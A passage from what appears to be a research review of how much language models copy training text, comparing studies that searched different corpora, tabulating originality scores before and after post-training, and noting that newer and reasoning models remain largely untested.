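Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the results may conflict because the studies searched different corpora. They searched OLMo's actual training data, whereas Lu and colleagues searched RedPajama, a collection of 900 million web documents, for every model. This difference could reverse a result. Suppose that 20 percent of a base model's output repeats phrases found only in its own training data and another 20 percent repeats phrases common across the web, and that post-training changes these shares to 5 and 30 percent. A search of the training data would show copying fall from 40 to 35 percent, while a search of RedPajama would show it rise from 20 to 30 percent.

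| Corpus searched | Base model, original text | Assistant, original text |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own training data | 60% | 65% |
| General web collection | 80% | 70% |

The stand-in corpus misses half of what the base model copied, so the base model looks more original than it is. The assistant's common phrases appear in both corpora.

But this explanation doesn't cover a result in *ParaPO*, which applied a version of the Creativity Index, averaged over runs of 5 to 11 words, to the same kinds of writing that Lu and colleagues used. Its corpus was the Pile, which is also only a stand-in for Llama's undisclosed training data.

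| Model | Stories | Poems | Speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 0.378 | 0.472 | 0.393 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.352 | 0.548 | 0.349 |
| Finished Tulu 3 8B | 0.488 | 0.654 | 0.398 |

Post-training raised originality here by about 24 percent on average, despite the stand-in corpus. Stories and speeches became less original at first, then recovered in the later stages. The post-training method therefore seems to matter at least as much as the corpus. Lu and colleagues tested older assistants, such as Llama 2 Chat and Tulu 2. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that they compared only one base model with its assistant. They published their model outputs, so anyone could search RedPajama for the same texts to find out how much the corpus changes the result.

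The results also depend on what counts as a match. Human novelists scored 52 percent higher than the models when Lu and colleagues counted only exact matches, and 102 percent higher when they also counted close paraphrases.

### Tests on models from 2025 and 2026

The published tests of originality and copyright instructions cover models released up to the end of 2024. The newest are Tulu 3, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and the GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 generation. A short search found no tests on chat models released in 2025 or 2026, and none on reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Aerni and colleagues measured copying by OpenAI's o1 models, which are early reasoning models, but left them out of the instruction test because the models didn't accept custom system prompts.

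The size of the effect on current models is therefore unknown. A reasoning model could plan its wording before answering, which might make a vague rule easier to apply. The search found no published test of the long rule against reproducing lyrics and book excerpts in Claude Fable 5.1's system prompt.

Some recent studies measure how much newer models copy when given no instruction against it. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had GPT models up to GPT-6-sol write research papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones, including papers from a 2019 conference that were probably in the training data. The researchers looked for shared runs of 8 and 13 words, ignoring any that also appeared in the abstract. The generated papers shared about as much text with their sources as with unrelated papers from the same collection, so the models did not reproduce the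 originals. The check compared each output with only one or two papers, so it would have missed text copied from anywhere else.

The audit of *Mimir* shows how much the choice of prompts can matter. Ordinary prompts produced only two matches of 50 or more tokens, while 2,000 prompts that gave the model the opening of a training text produced matches of that length with 847 training documents. If we tested an instruction not to copy on ordinary requests to this model, there would be almost no long copies to prevent. Supplying openings would provide plenty, but we would learn little about ordinary use.
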